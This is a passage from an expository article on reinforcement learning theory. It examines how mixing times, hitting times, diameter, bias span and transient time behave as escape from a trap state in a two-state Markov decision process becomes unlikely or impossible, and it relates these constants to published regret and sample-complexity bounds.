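# Mixing times and convergence constants near irreversible states

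## What are mixing time, hitting time and diameter, and when is a state irreversible?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent takes an action, receives a numerical reward, moves to a new situation, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Theorists have proved many guarantees about such agents, for instance that they will behave almost as well as possible after a certain number of steps. Most of these guarantees contain a constant that measures how hard it is for the agent to get from one situation to another, and this constant grows large where getting back is hard.

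Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, give a simple example of an irreversible state. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route is only 10 steps long, but it leads through a crowd, and on average one trip in a hundred ends with somebody there wrecking the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns more per trip on average, about 89 points against 80. But a robot that always takes it has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 trips, and once destroyed it earns nothing more.

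### Chains, policies and a model with two states

A Markov chain is a random process that moves among a set of states, where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one:

$$P(x,y) = \Pr(X_{t+1}=y \mid X_t=x).$$

The standard textbook, Levin and Peres's *Markov Chains and Mixing Times*, opens with a frog and two lily pads. Each pad has its own coin. Every morning the frog tosses the coin of the pad he is on and jumps to the other pad if it lands heads, which happens with probability p on one pad and q on the other. If we call the first pad g, for good, and the second b, for bad, this is about the smallest possible model of a serious mistake. The chance per step of moving from g to b is p, and the chance per step of getting back is q.

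A stationary distribution is a probability distribution over the states that a step of the chain leaves unchanged, so μ = μP. For the two-state chain, it puts weight q/(p+q) on g and p/(p+q) on b. Levin and Peres also show that the gap between the current probability of being in g and its long-run value is multiplied by 1 − p − q at every step.

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds choices. In state s the agent picks an action a, receives the reward r(s,a), and moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s,a). A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. Once the policy is fixed there is nothing left to choose, and the decision process becomes an ordinary Markov chain. The two-state model has two actions, "stay" and "risky", with these transitions:

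| State now | Action | Reward | Chance of g next | Chance of b next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | stay | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| g | risky | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| b | stay | 0 | q | 1 − q |
| b | risky | 0 | q | 1 − q |

Only the choice in g matters. An agent that always stays has entry probability p = 0, and one that always takes the risky action has p = 0.1. Both actions give the same reward in g, so an agent that does not know the table learns nothing about how they differ until it falls.

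The gain of a policy π is its long-run average reward per step,

$$\rho^{\pi}(s) = \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s\Big].$$

With q = 0.2, always staying has a gain of 1 from either state, while always taking the risky action has a gain of 2/3. Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann (2024) note in *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* that judging policies by gain doesn't require choosing a discount factor or a time horizon, but the result can be very sensitive to small changes in the process.

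Regret compares a learner with the best policy over a finite number of steps T. It is the reward that the best gain ρ* would have yielded minus what the learner expects to collect:

$$\Delta(T) = \rho^{*}T - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

The learner's average reward approaches the optimum if regret grows more slowly than T, but stays a constant amount below it if regret grows in proportion to T.

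### Which decision processes contain a trap

A state of a finite chain is recurrent if the chain, starting there, returns with probability one. Otherwise the state is transient. Recurrent states are grouped into classes. Within a class, every state can be reached from every other, and once the chain enters the class it never leaves. If a class has only one state, that state is absorbing. Levin and Peres prove that a finite chain has exactly one stationary distribution when it has exactly one recurrent class. With two recurrent classes, the chain's long-run behavior depends on where it started.

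The recurrent states of a decision process depend on the policy, so theorists classify the process by what holds across policies. The first four definitions below follow *REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2012), a paper on low-regret learning, and the last follows *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2024).

| Class | Condition | Small example | Room for a state with no way out? |
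|---|---|---|---|
| Ergodic | Under every policy, the agent can get from any state to any other | A machine that flips between two modes with probability 0.3 or 0.5, depending on the action | No |
| Unichain | Every policy has one recurrent class, plus perhaps some transient states | The two-state model with q > 0 | Only one in which every policy ends up |
| Communicating | For any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second | Two rooms with an open door; the agent may stay or walk through | No |
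| Weakly communicating | Communicating, apart from states that are transient under every policy | The same two rooms, entered through a one-way hall | Only one in which every policy ends up |
| Multichain | Some policy has two or more recurrent classes | The two-state model with q = 0 | Yes, including one that a careful agent would have avoided |

These classes overlap, and the name "multichain" is slightly misleading because a multichain MDP need not trap the agent. The two rooms with an open door are communicating, but they are also multichain, since an agent that never uses the door stays in the room where it started. For irreversible mistakes, the important distinction is whether an MDP is weakly communicating. In a weakly communicating MDP, the best achievable gain is the same from every starting state, so no single action can lower the gain the agent can still attain in the long run.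 In other MDPs, a single action can lower it.

For any positive q, the two-state model is unichain and communicating. It is not ergodic, because an agent that always stays never gets from g to b. At q = 0, an agent that always stays has two recurrent classes, g alone and b alone, so the model is not unichain. It is not weakly communicating either, because no action leads from b to g and g is not transient under every policy.

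Bartlett and Tewari do not go beyond the weakly communicating class because in a general process the agent might enter a state from which it cannot reach the good rewards, and then no algorithm can guarantee low regret. Zurek and Chen do study general processes, but they give the learner a generative model, a simulator it can sample from at any state and action. This learner can sample from b as often as it likes without getting stuck there.

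### Measuring how hard it is to get around

Mixing time rests on a distance between probability distributions. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event:

$$\|\mu-\nu\|_{TV} = \max_{A}|\mu(A)-\nu(A)| = \tfrac12\sum_x|\mu(x)-\nu(x)|.$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The mixing time of a chain with stationary distribution μ is the number of steps after which this distance is at most 1/4, whatever the starting state:

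$$t_{mix} = \min\Big\{t : \max_x\|P^t(x,\cdot)-\mu\|_{TV}\le \tfrac14\Big\}.$$

The threshold of 1/4 is a convention, but it must be below 1/2 for the argument Levin and Peres use to show that the distance is at most 2 to the power −ℓ after ℓ mixing times. Reinforcement learning papers often write the same condition as a summed absolute difference of at most 1/2.

When q = 0.2, the chain under the risky policy spends 2/3 of its time in g and 1/3 in b in the long run. The worst start is b, at distance 2/3 from this long-run distribution. The distance shrinks by a factor of 0.7 per step, so it drops below 1/4 after 3 steps. Under the safe policy, which always stays, the chain spends all its time in g in the long run. A start in b is then at distance 1, and the factor is 0.8, so dropping below 1/4 takes 7 steps. The safe policy therefore mixes more slowly than the risky one, and the uniform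 mixing time, the largest over all deterministic policies, is 7.

The hitting time is the expected number of steps to reach one state from another. From b to g it is 1/q, here 5 steps, under any policy. From g to b it is 10 steps for the risky policy and infinite for the one that always stays. The diameter D takes the fastest policy for each pair of states and then the worst pair:

$$D = \max_{s\neq s'}\ \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{s}[\tau_{s'}],$$

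where τ with subscript s′ stands for the first time the agent is in s′. At q = 0.2 the diameter is 10, and the trip that sets it is the one from g into b, which no sensible agent wants to make. Bartlett and Tewari define a "one-way diameter" that counts only trips to the most valuable state, and that gives 5.

Bias measures the same difficulty in units of reward. The bias of a state is the total reward the agent collects from there, over and above the gain:

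$$h^{\pi}(s) = \lim_{T\to\infty}\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{s}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(r_t-\rho^{\pi}(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

For chains that cycle, the limit is one of running averages. The bias span H is the largest bias minus the smallest under an optimal policy. In the two-state model, the optimal policy always stays and has a gain of 1. It misses no reward when it starts in g, but when it starts in b it misses one unit per step for 5 steps on average, so H = 5.

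*Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) lists D, H and the uniform mixing time as the standard complexity parameters in earlier work on average-reward RL. Other parameters serve narrower purposes. For example, the transient time bounds how long an agent can take to settle into states it will not leave, and the mismatch coefficient compares the states an optimal policy visits with the states in the learner's data.

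### How the three constants relate

With rewards between 0 and 1, H is never larger than D. Bartlett and Tewari prove this by considering an agent that starts in the worst state, takes the fastest route to the best state, and acts optimally from there. The trip takes at most D steps on average, and in each step the agent loses at most the gain, which is at most 1. The disadvantage of the worst state is therefore at most D.

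The gap between H and D can be arbitrarily large. Their example has a good state that the agent can never leave, with reward 1, and another state with reward 1 − α, from which one action leads to the good state with probability ε. Here H is α/ε, which is finite, while D is infinite because the agent can't return from the good state. (Strictly, the example falls outside their own class, because its other action keeps the agent in the lesser state forever, so that state is not transient under every policy. Giving that action an even smaller chance of reaching the good state fixes this.) The irreversible move in this example is an improvement, so an infinite diameter indicates that some move can't be undone, but not whether that move is good or bad.

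H is also at most 8 times the uniform mixing time (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2022, *Near Sample-Optimal Reduction-based Policy Learning for Average Reward MDP*). Intuitively, once a chain has mixed, the starting state hardly affects the reward, so the total rewards from two starting states can drift apart only during the first few mixing times.

Between D and the uniform mixing time no such inequality holds; each can be arbitrarily larger than the other. Two variations on the frog's pond are enough to see it:

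- Let the frog land on the second pad with probability 0.001 every morning, wherever he sits. The chain mixes in a single step, since the next position does not depend on the present one, but reaching the second pad takes 1,000 steps on average, so D = 1,000.
- Give each pad two actions, one that switches pads with probability 1/2 and one that switches with probability 0.001. The fast action makes D equal to 2. The policy that uses the slow action on both pads needs 347 steps to mix.

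If the slow action is replaced by one that always switches pads, the policy that takes it in every state alternates between the pads forever, so the uniform mixing time is infinite even though D is now 1. Diameter depends on the best policy for each trip, whereas mixing time depends on the worst policy overall, and Wang and colleagues ask why the worst policy should affect the difficulty of learning the best one. The objection is fair, but the worst policy still matters for spotting traps, because a learner that does not yet know the process may well be following it.

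### Why the guarantees need such constants

The two-state model rules out a useful regret bound that depends only on the number of states S, the number of actions A and the number of steps T. Suppose there is a second copy of the model with the labels of the two actions swapped. Until the first fall, the learner stays in g and receives reward 1 in both copies, so it cannot tell them apart. Whatever it does, in at least one copy it falls within the first hundred steps with a probability of about a half or more. If q is far smaller than 1/T, a learner that has fallen will most likely spend all its remaining steps in b, so its expected regret in that copy is roughly T/2 or worse. Since S and A are both 2 whatever the value of q, the bound must include some quantity that depends on q to distinguish this case from a harmless one.

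Auer and colleagues proved a regret bound of order DS√(AT), up to logarithmic factors, where D is the diameter. Bartlett and Tewari replaced D with H for weakly communicating processes, provided the learner has an upper bound on H. Some dependence on D is unavoidable, because Auer and colleagues also showed that every algorithm has regret of at least order √(DSAT) on some process. When the learner has a simulator, Zurek and Chen showed that it can find a policy within ε of the best gain using order SAH/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the known lower bound.

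### Irreversible and nearly irreversible

A state is strictly irreversible when the probability of returning from it is zero under every policy. In the two-state model, b is strictly irreversible when q = 0 and only nearly irreversible when q is positive but tiny. Baumann and colleagues call a state "escapable" if the agent can leave it and reach the best recurrent class. By this definition, b is escapable whenever q is above zero.

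Formal assumptions also separate q = 0 from q > 0. Wang and colleagues note that a process has a finite diameter exactly when it is communicating, and the two-state model is communicating whenever q > 0. For average-reward problems, the survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every policy has a unique stationary distribution and that a single finite mixing time holds for all policies. This excludes q = 0, where the policy that always stays has more than one stationary distribution. It allows q to be one in a trillion, because it sets no upper limit on the mixing time. At one step per second, returning from b would then take about 32,000 years on average.

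The bias span H is a partial exception. Zurek and Chen note that H is finite in every process with finitely many states and actions, including those with traps, so requiring a finite H excludes none of these processes. The theorems that use H exclude traps by requiring the process to be weakly communicating.

The gain does not help separate the two cases either. From b, the best gain is 1 for every positive q and 0 at q = 0. Yet with q at one in a billion, an agent in b has about a 0.1% chance of leaving within a million steps, so over that time it will almost certainly earn exactly what a trapped agent earns. The person who writes the model often chooses which case describes a real loss. If the owner of the delivery robot will eventually buy a replacement, q is small and positive and the theorems apply. Otherwise q is zero and they do not, although the two wrecks look the same on any ordinary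 day.

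## What happens to mixing and hitting times as the chance of escape shrinks?

As q falls towards zero, the mixing time grows without limit under some policies. Under the most careless policy in the two-state model, however, it never exceeds 14 steps, which is also its value when escape is impossible. The trap therefore cannot always be detected from the mixing time.

### Solving the two-state chain

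Fix a policy with entry probability p, and let x_t be the probability that the agent is in g after t steps. The agent is in g one step later if it was there and did not fall, or if it was in b and escaped:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-p)\,x_t + q\,(1-x_t) = q + (1-p-q)\,x_t.$$

Setting the two sides equal gives the stationary probability of g, q/(p+q). Subtracting this value from both sides and repeating the step t times gives

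$$x_t - \frac{q}{p+q} = (1-p-q)^t\Big(x_0 - \frac{q}{p+q}\Big).$$

The factor 1 − p − q is the second eigenvalue of the transition matrix. An eigenvalue is a number by which a matrix scales some particular vector. Every transition matrix has the eigenvalue 1, which belongs to the stationary distribution. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, here (1 − p) + (1 − q), so the other eigenvalue is 1 − p − q.

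With only two states, the total variation distance between two distributions is the difference in the probability they give to g. An agent that starts in g is at distance p/(p+q) from the stationary distribution, and one that starts in b is at distance q/(p+q). Both distances shrink by the same factor per step, so the distance from the worst start is

$$d(t) = \frac{\max(p,q)}{p+q}\,|1-p-q|^t.$$

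Solving d(t) ≤ 1/4 for t gives the mixing time:

$$t_{mix} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\!\big(4\max(p,q)/(p+q)\big)}{-\ln|1-p-q|} \right\rceil .$$

The numerator lies between ln 2 ≈ 0.69, when p = q, and ln 4 ≈ 1.39, when one of the two probabilities is zero. For small p and q, the denominator is close to p + q, so the mixing time is roughly between 0.69/(p+q) and 1.39/(p+q). A large p can therefore keep the mixing time short however small q becomes.

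The hitting time from b to g averages 1/q steps, regardless of p, but individual waits vary widely. Half of all agents have left b after about 0.69/q steps, while 37% are still there after 1/q.

The opposite trip takes 10 steps with the risky action, so the diameter D is also 1/q when q is 0.1 or less. At q = 0, D is infinite, while the bias span and the transient time are small again.

### Three policies and one vanishing escape

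Suppose q shrinks while the agent follows one of three policies. The risky policy keeps p at 0.1, and the safe policy keeps it at 0. The third policy takes the risky action in g with probability 10q, so p = q. This agent takes the risky action less often as the trap gets harder to escape, and at q = 0.001 it does so once per hundred steps.

| Escape probability q | Hitting time from b to g (also D) | t_mix, risky policy (p = 0.1) | t_mix, random policy (p = q) | t_mix, safe policy (p = 0) |
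|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 12 | 35 | 138 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 13 | 347 | 1,386 |
| 0 | infinite | 14 | infinite | infinite |

Under the risky policy, the agent falls after 10 steps on average and is then almost always in b, wherever it started. This is enough to make the mixing time short, because the mixing time measures only how quickly the starting state stops mattering. At q = 0, the stationary distribution puts all its weight on the trap b, and an agent that started in g is there after 14 steps with a probability of 77%. Between q = 0.1 and q = 0.001, the wait for a return from b grows a hundredfold, while the mixing time grows by nine steps.

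The safe policy's mixing time is long only because an agent may start in b. An agent that starts in g and always stays is at the stationary distribution from the beginning. One that starts in b gets close to it only once the probability of still being in b has dropped to 1/4, which takes about 1.39/q steps. So the safe policy's mixing time measures how slowly an agent leaves b, and the risky policy's measures how quickly it falls in. The two policies differ in this way because the mixing time depends on p + q, and the larger probability dominates that sum. Under the random policy both passages are equally slow, and the mixing time is about 0.35/q.

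A policy with a long mixing time can still perform well. At q = 0.001, an agent that never takes the risky action has a mixing time of 1,386 steps and a gain of 1. If it takes the risky action once in a hundred steps, the mixing time drops to 347 steps and the gain to 1/2. An agent that takes it once in ten steps has a mixing time of 117 steps and a gain of 1/11, and one that always takes it has a mixing time of 13 steps and a gain of 1/101. Choosing the policy with the shortest mixing time would therefore mean choosing the worst of the four.

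### When the mixing time diverges

The table follows a rule that holds for any chain with a fixed, finite number of states. As q goes to zero, the mixing time diverges if the limiting chain (q = 0) has two or more recurrent classes, and stays bounded if it has only one and that class is aperiodic.

The reason is easiest to see with two copies of the chain that start in different states. Let $\bar d(t)$ be the largest total variation distance between their distributions after t steps, over all pairs of starting states. Levin and Peres prove that

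$$d(t) \le \bar d(t) \le 2\,d(t).$$

Suppose the limiting chain has two recurrent classes, and start one copy in each. Neither copy ever leaves its class, so their distributions never overlap and $\bar d(t)$ is 1 for every t. For any fixed t, the t-step transition probabilities change continuously with q, so $\bar d(t)$ is still above 0.6 when q is small enough. Then d(t) is above 0.3, and the chain has not mixed by step t. Since this holds for every t, the mixing time grows without bound as q shrinks.

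If the chain at q = 0 has a single recurrent class and that class is aperiodic, the distance $\bar d(t)$ between the two distributions is below 1/5 after some number of steps t. By the same continuity, $\bar d(t)$ is below 1/4 for every sufficiently small q, so the mixing time is at most t for all such q.

Under the risky policy, the limiting chain has one recurrent class, b, and everything drains into it. Under the safe policy g and b are both recurrent classes at q = 0, and the random policy has the same limit because its p vanishes too. Whether b is a bad place to be does not enter the argument. The mixing time depends on whether the limiting chain still has more than one place to end up. (The argument also needs the number of states to stay fixed, since mixing times can grow exponentially when states are added.)

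### The worst case over all policies

The uniform mixing time is the largest mixing time over all deterministic policies, so it reflects the closing trap even when the risky policy's own mixing time does not. In the two-state model it always equals the safe policy's mixing time, which is 1,386 steps at q = 0.001 and goes to infinity as 1/q. A guarantee built on the uniform mixing time therefore weakens as the trap closes, even if the learner follows the risky policy. If a policy can keep the agent out of b, then at q = 0 the agent's final state under that policy depends on where it starts, so the policy's mixing time must diverge as q shrinks.

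The result is different when the trap is unavoidable. If "stay" also moves the agent to b with probability 0.01 per step, then at q = 0 every policy ends in b, and the uniform mixing time is 138 steps, although D is infinite. This finite value is consistent with the gains, since every policy has a gain of 0 and none is a mistake in the long run. Taking the risky action is still a mistake over a finite time, because the agent collects 10 units of reward on average before it falls into b, compared with 100 if it stays.

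The uniform mixing time can also be large when the agent can easily escape by choosing the right action. Zurek, Zamir and Chen (2025), in *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL*, use a process close to the running example. One state has reward 1 and the other has reward 0. In each state, the action "stay" keeps the agent where it is, and the action "leave" has a small chance of moving it to the other state. The best policy stays in the rewarding state and chooses "leave" in the other, where escape takes T steps on average. They modify "stay" in the zero-reward state to have a chance of order 1/m² of moving the agent to the rewarding state, so that every policy has a single recurrent class. The number m can be arbitrarily large.

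With T = 100, m = 1,000 and that tiny chance set to one in a million, the best policy mixes in 138 steps. The policy that stays in both states takes about 1.4 million, so the uniform mixing time is at least that long. Increasing m raises the uniform mixing time further without making it harder for an agent that uses "leave" to return. Zurek and colleagues describe such processes as formally unichain but qualitatively close to processes that are not.

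The uniform mixing time diverges when some policy would get stuck, so it can't distinguish a state that traps every policy from one that traps only some. In the running example, b is a trap under every policy because q is the same for both actions. In the example of Zurek and colleagues, only an agent that always chooses to stay is trapped. The diameter distinguishes the two cases by the time needed to return, because it uses the fastest policy for each trip.

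### Long mixing times without a trap

A chain can also mix slowly when the agent leaves every state quickly. If p = q = 0.999, which no policy in the running example can produce, an agent in g falls at almost every step and returns at almost every following step. The expected time to reach either state from the other is about 1.001 steps, so neither state is irreversible. But the second eigenvalue is 1 − 0.999 − 0.999 = −0.998, and the mixing time is 347 steps.

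That is also the mixing time at p = q = 0.001, where the eigenvalue is +0.998 and the agent takes 1,000 steps on average to leave b. The mixing time formula uses only the eigenvalue's absolute value, so it gives the same result for a chain that almost never changes state and one that almost always does. In both, the starting state still matters after hundreds of steps. In the first chain, the agent is probably still where it began. In the second, an observer can predict the agent's position from its starting state and whether the number of steps is even or odd.

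At p = q = 1 the chain alternates strictly and never converges. Levin and Peres call such a chain periodic and describe a standard repair, the "lazy" version, which stays put with probability 1/2 at each step and otherwise moves as the original chain would. This replaces each eigenvalue λ with (1 + λ)/2. The lazy version of the nearly alternating chain has the eigenvalue 0.001 and mixes in one step. For the slow chain with p = q = 0.001, the lazy version takes 693 steps, twice as many as the original. An analyst who knows the transition matrix can therefore use the lazy version to tell whether a chain mixes slowly because it keeps alternating or because it rarely changes state. This doesn't help with the risky policy, whose lazy version has a mixing time of 28 steps at q = 0.

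Periodic chains also occur in practice. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data* (Peng, 2026) describes a warehouse whose demand follows a fixed cycle of seasons, with the season included in the state. After any number of steps the season is certain, but the stationary distribution gives each season the same weight. With four seasons, the distance to the stationary distribution never drops below 3/4, so the mixing time is infinite. Every hitting time is still finite if the warehouse can get from any state to any other.

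### Guarantees that use hitting times

The difference affects guarantees for learning algorithms. Q-learning is an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimated value for each pair of state and action. In its asynchronous form it follows a single trajectory and updates only the entry for the pair it has just visited. The values are discounted sums of future reward, in which a reward t steps ahead has the weight γ to the power t, with γ below 1. Peng (2026), in *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning*, proves that, up to constants and logarithms, the number of steps

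$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\mu_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2} + \mathfrak{h}_\star$$

is enough to estimate every value to within ε, for ε up to 1. Here μ_min is the smallest stationary probability of any state–action pair, and 𝔥⋆ is the largest expected hitting time between two pairs when the chain runs backwards in time. An earlier bound by Li and colleagues has the same first term, but its second term is t_mix/((1−γ)μ_min).

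In Peng's example, the agent switches between two states with probability 1 − α, where α is small. Each state has two identical actions, which the agent picks with equal probability. The chain looks the same forwards and backwards, and the smallest stationary probability of any state-action pair is 1/4.

For any target pair, the expected time to reach it is 4 steps if the agent is in the right state but has just taken the wrong action. From the other state it is 2 + 1/(1 − α), which is at most 10/3 for α up to 1/4. The maximum, 𝔥⋆, is therefore 4 for every α in that range, while the mixing time grows in proportion to 1/α. At α = 0 the chain is periodic, so the mixing-time bound no longer applies, but the hitting-time bound still does.

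How much this reduces the total depends on the size of the first term. With α = 0.001, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the first term is 40,000 steps, the old second term is about 13,900, and the new one is 4. The old second term exceeds the first only when α is below about 0.00035. At γ = 0.99 the first term is so much larger that the old second term exceeds it only when the mixing time is more than a million steps. The improvement therefore matters little for the total unless the alternation is almost perfect or the discount factor is moderate. Still, it shows that slow mixing of this kind does not hinder learning.

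Peng uses another two-state process, in which the agent switches states with a small probability, to prove that slow hitting is an obstacle. Every reward is 1, so every true value is 1/(1−γ), and the table starts at zero. Until the agent visits the second state, that state's entries stay at zero and the error is as large as it can be. If the probability of switching is 0.001, the agent has a 37% chance of still being in its first state after 1,000 steps. No choice of step size helps, because the algorithm updates only the entries it visits.

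### Which hitting time

"Hitting time" can mean several things in a guarantee, and not all of them grow as the chance of escape shrinks. Peng uses the largest expected hitting time over all pairs of states, which in the two-state chain is the larger of 1/p and 1/q. Zurek and colleagues introduce the policy hitting radius, which is the longest expected time to reach a state from any starting state, minimized over the state to be reached. In the two-state chain, this is the smaller of 1/p and 1/q.

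| Chain | t_mix | t_mix, lazy version | Hitting time from b to g | Largest hitting time | Policy hitting radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky policy, q = 0.001 | 13 | 27 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Risky policy, q = 0 | 14 | 28 | infinite | infinite | 10 |
| Random policy, p = q = 0.001 | 347 | 693 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Safe policy, q = 0.001 | 1,386 | 2,772 | 1,000 | infinite | 1,000 |
| Nearly alternating, p = q = 0.999 | 347 | 1 | 1.001 | 1.001 | 1.001 |

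Under the risky policy, the radius stays at 10 steps even when escape is impossible, because the easiest state to reach is b itself. Like the mixing time, it fails to detect the trap, although it avoids the mixing time's false alarm from alternation. The largest hitting time, by contrast, is infinite for the safe policy, because an agent that always stays never reaches b, so a theorem that requires it to be finite excludes the one policy that behaves perfectly. Only the time from b to g measures the trap in every row, but using it requires knowing in advance which state is bad.

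Under the risky policy, the trap also reduces μ_min, the smallest stationary probability of any state. Levin and Peres prove that, in a chain where every state can reach every other, the stationary probability of a state is one divided by the expected time between visits to it. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.001, the agent returns to g every 101 steps on average, so μ_min is 1/101. As q shrinks to zero, so does μ_min.

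For chains that are not periodic, Peng uses it to turn mixing times into hitting times, and shows that 𝔥⋆ is at most

$$\frac{2\,t_{mix}}{\mu_{\min}}\Big\lceil \log_2 \frac{2}{\mu_{\min}}\Big\rceil .$$

For this chain that gives about 21,000 steps, while the actual value is 1,000. The estimate is loose, but it grows as escape becomes less likely. A bound that contains t_mix divided by μ_min therefore gets worse as q shrinks, even though t_mix never exceeds 14.

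## Which constants become small again when escape is impossible?

The bias span H and the transient time B grow as q shrinks, just as the diameter does. But at q = 0 in the two-state model, H drops to 0 and B to 10 instead of becoming infinite. One of the few guarantees that cover processes with traps depends on H and B, so it is much stronger for a trap with no exit than for one that is nearly impossible to escape.

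### Bias span and transient time in the two-state model

When a policy has a single recurrent class, its gain ρ and bias h satisfy the Poisson equation:

$$\rho + h(s) = r(s) + \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,h(s').$$

The optimal policy always stays in g. For every q above 0 its gain is 1 from either state, so in b the equation becomes

$$1 + h(b) = 0 + q\,h(g) + (1-q)\,h(b), \qquad\text{hence}\qquad h(g)-h(b) = \frac1q .$$

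For every positive q, H = 1/q. At q = 0, an agent in g earns 1 per step and has a gain of 1, while an agent in b earns 0 per step and has a gain of 0, so both biases are zero and H = 0. The loss from being in b, which was a finite sum counted in the bias, is now one unit per step forever and is counted in the gain.

B is the largest expected time before the agent enters a recurrent class, taken over all deterministic policies and starting states. If q is positive, b is transient under the safe policy, and the agent takes 1/q steps on average to leave it. Under the risky policy both states are recurrent, so the time is zero. At q = 0, the safe policy has two recurrent classes and no transient state, while under the risky policy g is transient and the agent takes 10 steps on average to fall into b.

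| Escape probability q | Bias span H | Transient time B | B + H | Bias span of the risky policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 9.1 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 9.9 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The last column uses the formula 1/(p+q), which also follows from the Poisson equation. For the risky policy, this quantity approaches its value at q = 0 smoothly, and only the optimal policy's bias span jumps there.

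### How many samples a simulator has to supply

For any process with finitely many states and actions, with or without traps, Zurek and Chen prove that a learner with a generative model can find a policy whose gain is within ε of the best from every starting state, using a number of samples of order

$$\frac{SA\,(B+H)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. With S = A = 2 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 800,000 samples at q = 0.001 and 4,000 at q = 0.

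Zurek and Chen's algorithm samples every state-action pair equally often and builds a table of the observed transition frequencies. It then adds tiny random amounts to the rewards, which makes the best policy easy to compute exactly, and solves the discounted version of the estimated process. They set the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent plans, in proportion to (B+H)/ε. A policy's discounted value is about its gain times 1/(1−γ), so an error of B + H in the discounted value becomes an error of about ε in the gain. They had made the same calculation for weakly communicating processes, with H in place of B + H, in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs* (2023).

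Zurek and Chen show with a three-state process that H alone is not enough in general. In state 1 the agent chooses between two actions. Each time it takes the first, it receives a reward of 1 and moves with probability 1/T to state 3, where it stays forever with reward 0. The second leads to state 2, where it stays forever with reward 0.5 per step. The best gain is 0.5 from states 1 and 2 and 0 from state 3. H is 0 but B is T, and the learner needs about T samples of the first action before it sees a single move to state 3. Until then it has no reason to avoid that action.

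The example remains difficult even when the agent knows every probability. Repeating the tempting action has a discounted value of 1/(1−γ+γ/T), and the safe action, moving to state 2, has a value of 0.5/(1−γ). The safe action has the higher value only when 1/(1−γ) is larger than T + 1. With T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the tempting action is worth 91 and the safe one 50, so an agent that plans with this discount factor ends up in state 3 with probability one. B therefore measures how much further ahead the agent must look to find out which recurrent class it will enter.

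Zurek and Chen also prove that, for any B ≥ 1, every algorithm that reliably finds a near-optimal policy needs on the order of B log(SA)/ε² samples per state-action pair on some process with transient time B and H = 0. Earlier work had shown that some processes require on the order of H/ε² samples per pair. Together, these lower bounds match the upper bound up to logarithmic factors.

Suppose an action leaves a transient state with probability 1/B, and then leads with equal probability to a class with reward 1 or a class with reward 0. A second action leaves at the same rate, but reaches the class with reward 1 with probability 1/2 + ε when it does. The learner needs on the order of 1/ε² exits to tell the two actions apart, and only one sample in B produces an exit on average, which gives the factor B/ε².

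### When a true trap is the easier case

The bound is a worst case over all processes with the same constants, but the two-state model is easy to learn for every q. With 44 samples of the risky action in g, the learner has a 99% chance of seeing a fall, and staying is then the obvious choice. Near-traps require many samples when the actions are harder to tell apart. Suppose q = 0.001 and both actions in g can cause a fall, one with probability 0.001 per step and the other with probability 0.0014. Their gains are 0.50 and 0.42. To pick the better one with 95% confidence, a learner needs about 40,000 samples of each.

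At q = 0 both of these actions have a gain of 0, so the learner doesn't need to tell them apart. If the trap has no exit, the gain depends only on whether an action can lead there, not how quickly. The sample requirement can therefore fall sharply, even though the two actions keep the agent in g for 1,000 and 714 steps on average.

An agent can learn about a true trap from few samples only if it falls in quickly. Zurek and Chen's algorithm takes B + H as an input, and in a two-state process with a true trap, a value of 10 implies that any action that can lead from g into b does so with probability at least 0.1. An action that has not caused a fall in 44 samples is therefore probably safe. If the risky action had an entry probability of 0.001, B at q = 0 would be 1,000 and the sample requirement would be a hundred times larger. *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities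 for Average-Reward RL* removes the need to know H in advance, but only for weakly communicating processes, which excludes the two-state model at q = 0.

Recorded data can be harder to learn from than a simulator, because the learner cannot request the samples it lacks. Zurek and colleagues show that a learner with a fixed dataset needs samples even from states that the target policy visits only in passing. For each such state, their guarantee requires on the order of the squared policy hitting radius in samples, and they give a hard example showing that this requirement cannot be weakened much. In the running example, the safe policy spends no time in b in the long run, but at q = 0.001 its radius is 1,000, so the guarantee requires about a million samples from b. At q = 0 the safe policy's radius is infinite, whereas B + H becomes small again.

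Unlike a learner with a simulator, an agent that learns by acting in the world has a harder problem at q = 0 than at q = 0.001. At q = 0.001, it loses about 1,000 units of reward with each fall, then returns to g having learned something. At q = 0, it learns just as much from the first fall but earns nothing for the rest of the run, so it cannot achieve low regret. B + H = 10 therefore does not mean that the trap is harmless.

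### Why the limit jumps

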